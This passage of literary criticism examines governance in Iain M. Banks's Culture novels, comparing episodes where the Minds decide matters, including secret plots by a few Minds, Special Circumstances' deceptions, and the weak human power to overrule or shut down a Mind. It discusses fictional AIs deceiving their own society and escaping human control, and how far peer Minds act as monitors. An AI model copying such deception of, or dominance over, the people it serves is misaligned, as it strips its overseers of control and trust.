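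Both sides can use the line, whatever the debacle was. It shows the Culture investigating a failure and writing down limits. But a list of allowed subterfuges implies that some deception is routine, and nothing in the line suggests that anyone asked the public what should be on it.

### The Chelgrian civil war

In *Look to Windward*, the Chelgrian civil war broke out after Special Circumstances tried to loosen the caste system by arranging for someone from the lowest caste to become president.

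Banks told Roberts that this was "the Culture getting it wrong, but at least they admit it". He hoped readers would see how horrified and guilty the Culture felt, and how nearly unique the disaster was. This is the best example of the Culture correcting itself, because it admitted an appalling mistake even though the truth would make the Chelgrians hate the Culture.

The correction has limits, though. Banks mentions no penalty for whoever planned the intervention. Lawyers, Guns & Money complains that the novel includes little about how the Culture could have misjudged the Chelgrians so badly, or whether the mistake reveals a political blind spot. Adding a disaster to the statistics may improve the next estimate of risk, but it doesn't explain why such clever planners failed to see that a ruling caste might fight to keep its position.

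The Chelgrians also have nowhere to take their complaint. Their leaders want one Culture death for each Chelgrian death, so they send an agent to destroy the Hub of Masaq' Orbital. The Mind there finds out and foils the attack. In the epilogue, a Culture weapon tracks down two of the Chelgrians behind it and kills them horribly, without offering them a choice of redesign, a smaller job or exile.

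Norman argues that the Culture keeps itself from turning into an empire by constantly analysing itself. The Chelgrian case supports him, since the Culture volunteered the truth about a disaster it had caused, which few empires do. But the Culture is still judging its own conduct, and the people it harms have to rely on its honesty.

### The episodes compared

| Episode | Who decided | Were humans told? | Was it admitted? | What followed |
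|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Idiran War | Ships and habitats, by vote | Yes | It was never secret | The Culture won, and a minority split off |
| The plot against the Affront | A few Minds in the Interesting Times Gang | Not beforehand, and apparently not afterwards | Other Minds exposed it | The plotters were apparently punished, and the Affront stayed as they were |
| The Chelgrian civil war | Special Circumstances | Apparently only afterwards | Yes | Billions died, and the Culture became more cautious |
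| Gurgeh's journey to Azad | Special Circumstances | Most didn't know that the empire existed | Partly, to Gurgeh | The empire fell |
| Zakalwe's wars in *Use of Weapons* | Special Circumstances | Zakalwe never saw the larger plan | No public admission in the story | He went on to more wars |
| Leaving Earth alone in *The State of the Art* | The Mind in charge of the expedition | The crew knew, but Earth didn't | Not to Earth | Earth became a control group for measuring the effects of intervention |
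| The *Grey Area*'s killings | The ship itself | The ship was notorious | It was an open secret | Other Minds shunned the ship but let it continue |

Special Circumstances repeatedly manipulates other societies in secret and misleads the humans who carry out the work. Zakalwe props up a tyrant in one place and stirs up a civil war in another, trusting that his work serves a greater good. On this evidence, the methods used against the Affront were normal for Special Circumstances.

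But only one of these episodes involves Minds tricking the Culture itself into a war. The other Minds were alarmed because the plotters used Special Circumstances' methods against their own side instead of against foreigners. Their alarm is some comfort to the Culture's citizens but very little to its neighbours. Each explanation is right about part of the plot, since luring the Affront into a mistake was ordinary work for Special Circumstances, but deceiving the whole Culture was a breach.

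### Humans who say no

Humans don't overrule a Mind on a large question in any of these episodes, in *Excession*, or in Banks's essay. The Idiran War vote isn't a clear example either, because Banks doesn't describe the humans voting one way and the Minds the other.

The closest the Culture comes to having a human in command is treated as a joke. Lawyers, Guns & Money describes a character in *The State of the Art* who declares himself captain. The Mind that actually runs the ship fondly plays along, while the other passengers roll their eyes.

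A few humans influence Minds because they have skills the Minds find useful. Fal 'Ngeestra in *Consider Phlebas* is a Referrer. Norman describes Referrers as people with exceptional insight whom the Culture asks for help with problems that seem impossible to solve. The Minds respect her advice, but they can ignore it.

Humans can also refuse a Mind in their own affairs. When the *Sleeper Service* brings Genar-Hofoen aboard, Dajeil says she doesn't want to see him. Fetlińska quotes the reaction of the ship's avatar, the humanlike body through which it talks to her. "But I brought him all this way!" it cries, then pulls up its feet and hugs its legs. Although the ship has eighty thousand warships, it can't or won't make her talk to him, and she does so later by her own choice.

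In theory, humans could do more than refuse; they could shut a Mind down. *Excession* compares a Mind to an ancient electric computer, which becomes "a lump of matter" if somebody unplugs it. In the novel, Minds become vulnerable when they lose themselves in the imaginary universes they build for fun. However, the passage is about how much Minds depend on the physical world, and no human in the story comes close to shutting one down.

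Choosing which Mind runs a habitat would be a more peaceful form of control. But in the one change of Hub that critics describe, the outgoing Mind chooses its successor. This Mind, which foiled the Chelgrian attack, decides to die, and Jacobs notes in The New Atlantis that it first makes sure its successor will look after the Orbital. The residents may be happy with the successor, and they could presumably call a ballot if they weren't.

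### What the novels leave out

All of this evidence comes from a biased sample, since the novels mostly follow Contact and Special Circumstances. Routine agreement on local matters, such as where to put a park, could hardly have sustained ten books. The later novels focus even less on life within the Culture. Lawyers, Guns & Money points out that *Matter*, *Surface Detail* and *The Hydrogen Sonata* are about neighbouring civilisations, with the Culture in a supporting role at best.

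The number of conspiracies in the novels is almost no evidence of how often the Culture decides important things in secret. If the Culture made ten thousand important decisions in a century and only five involved a conspiracy, a novelist looking for a plot would still pick from those five. The novels might look exactly the same if five thousand of the decisions involved conspiracies.

The characters' response to the plot is better evidence about the Culture than the plot itself, because novels often depict unusual events. The reference to "allowed subterfuges" suggests that the Culture expects its agents to deceive people. But the alarm of the *Serious Callers Only* and its friends suggests that nobody expected a plot against the Culture itself.

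The bias hides much that would help the defence. Banks describes ways the Culture corrects itself without plotting or even voting. People can change sex easily, so if life were better for one sex, more people would switch to it until the pressure for equality became too strong to ignore. Anyone can also get high at will, so if most people chose to spend their lives drugged, everyone would know that something was wrong with reality. He says that mechanisms like these brought the Culture to a fairly steady state thousands of years ago. No Mind has to permit them, and a Mind would struggle to fake the results. But they work only on problems that people can feel in their own lives, so they can't correct a secret plot against the Affront.

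Much of *Look to Windward* takes place on an Orbital, and it is also the novel in which residents vote over their cable cars. More books set in ordinary habitats would probably include more votes, and might even include one in which a human majority defeats its Hub.

The bias matters less for war and intervention, the decisions that critics care about most. Contact handles both, so novels about Contact are the right place to look for them, even if Banks picked the most dramatic cases. *The Culture*, an archived encyclopedia article, says that the Culture tends to make major decisions by consensus among its Minds and, "if appropriate", its citizens. Its one example of the whole population deciding is the vote on the Idiran War. The article doesn't specify who decides when to ask the citizens, and in *Excession* a few Minds decided not to ask them.

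### What Minds can and can't do for humans

The checks that worked in *Excession* were all Minds checking other Minds. They worked only after the keeper had died and the war had begun, but they did stop the plotters from getting what they wanted. Human governments have similar checks, as when judges restrain ministers or one house of a parliament blocks the other. James Madison, who helped write the American constitution, called such arrangements "auxiliary precautions" and thought the main control on a government was its dependence on the people. The Culture has many auxiliary precautions, but its Minds depend on the people only for company.

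Having many Minds also helps less if they think alike. Suppose a plot has to get past three observers, each with an even chance of objecting to it. If they judge independently, it gets past all three only one time in eight. If their sympathies are so alike that either all of them object or none does, it succeeds half the time, however many observers there are. Banks says that other AIs have designed nearly all the Culture's AIs, within broad limits. The Minds certainly quarrel, but they may well share blind spots.

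The first two Minds to suspect the plot were both Eccentrics. The *Killing Time* joined them partly out of wounded pride, and the *Sleeper Service* had spent forty years on its own. The Culture's loose boundaries may therefore be one of its better safeguards, because a stricter civilisation might have redesigned these ships long before it needed them.

These checks help humans as long as some Mind takes their side. They ruled out dictatorship by the plotters, who couldn't impose their war once other Minds opposed it. But they would be useless if the Minds agreed on something that most humans opposed. Banks never wrote that story, so readers can't know whether the Minds would give way. The taboo on reading human brains gives some reason to hope they would, since nearly every Mind accepts a limit that benefits only weaker beings. However, the Minds follow the taboo by choice, and little happens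 to the *Grey Area* for breaking it.
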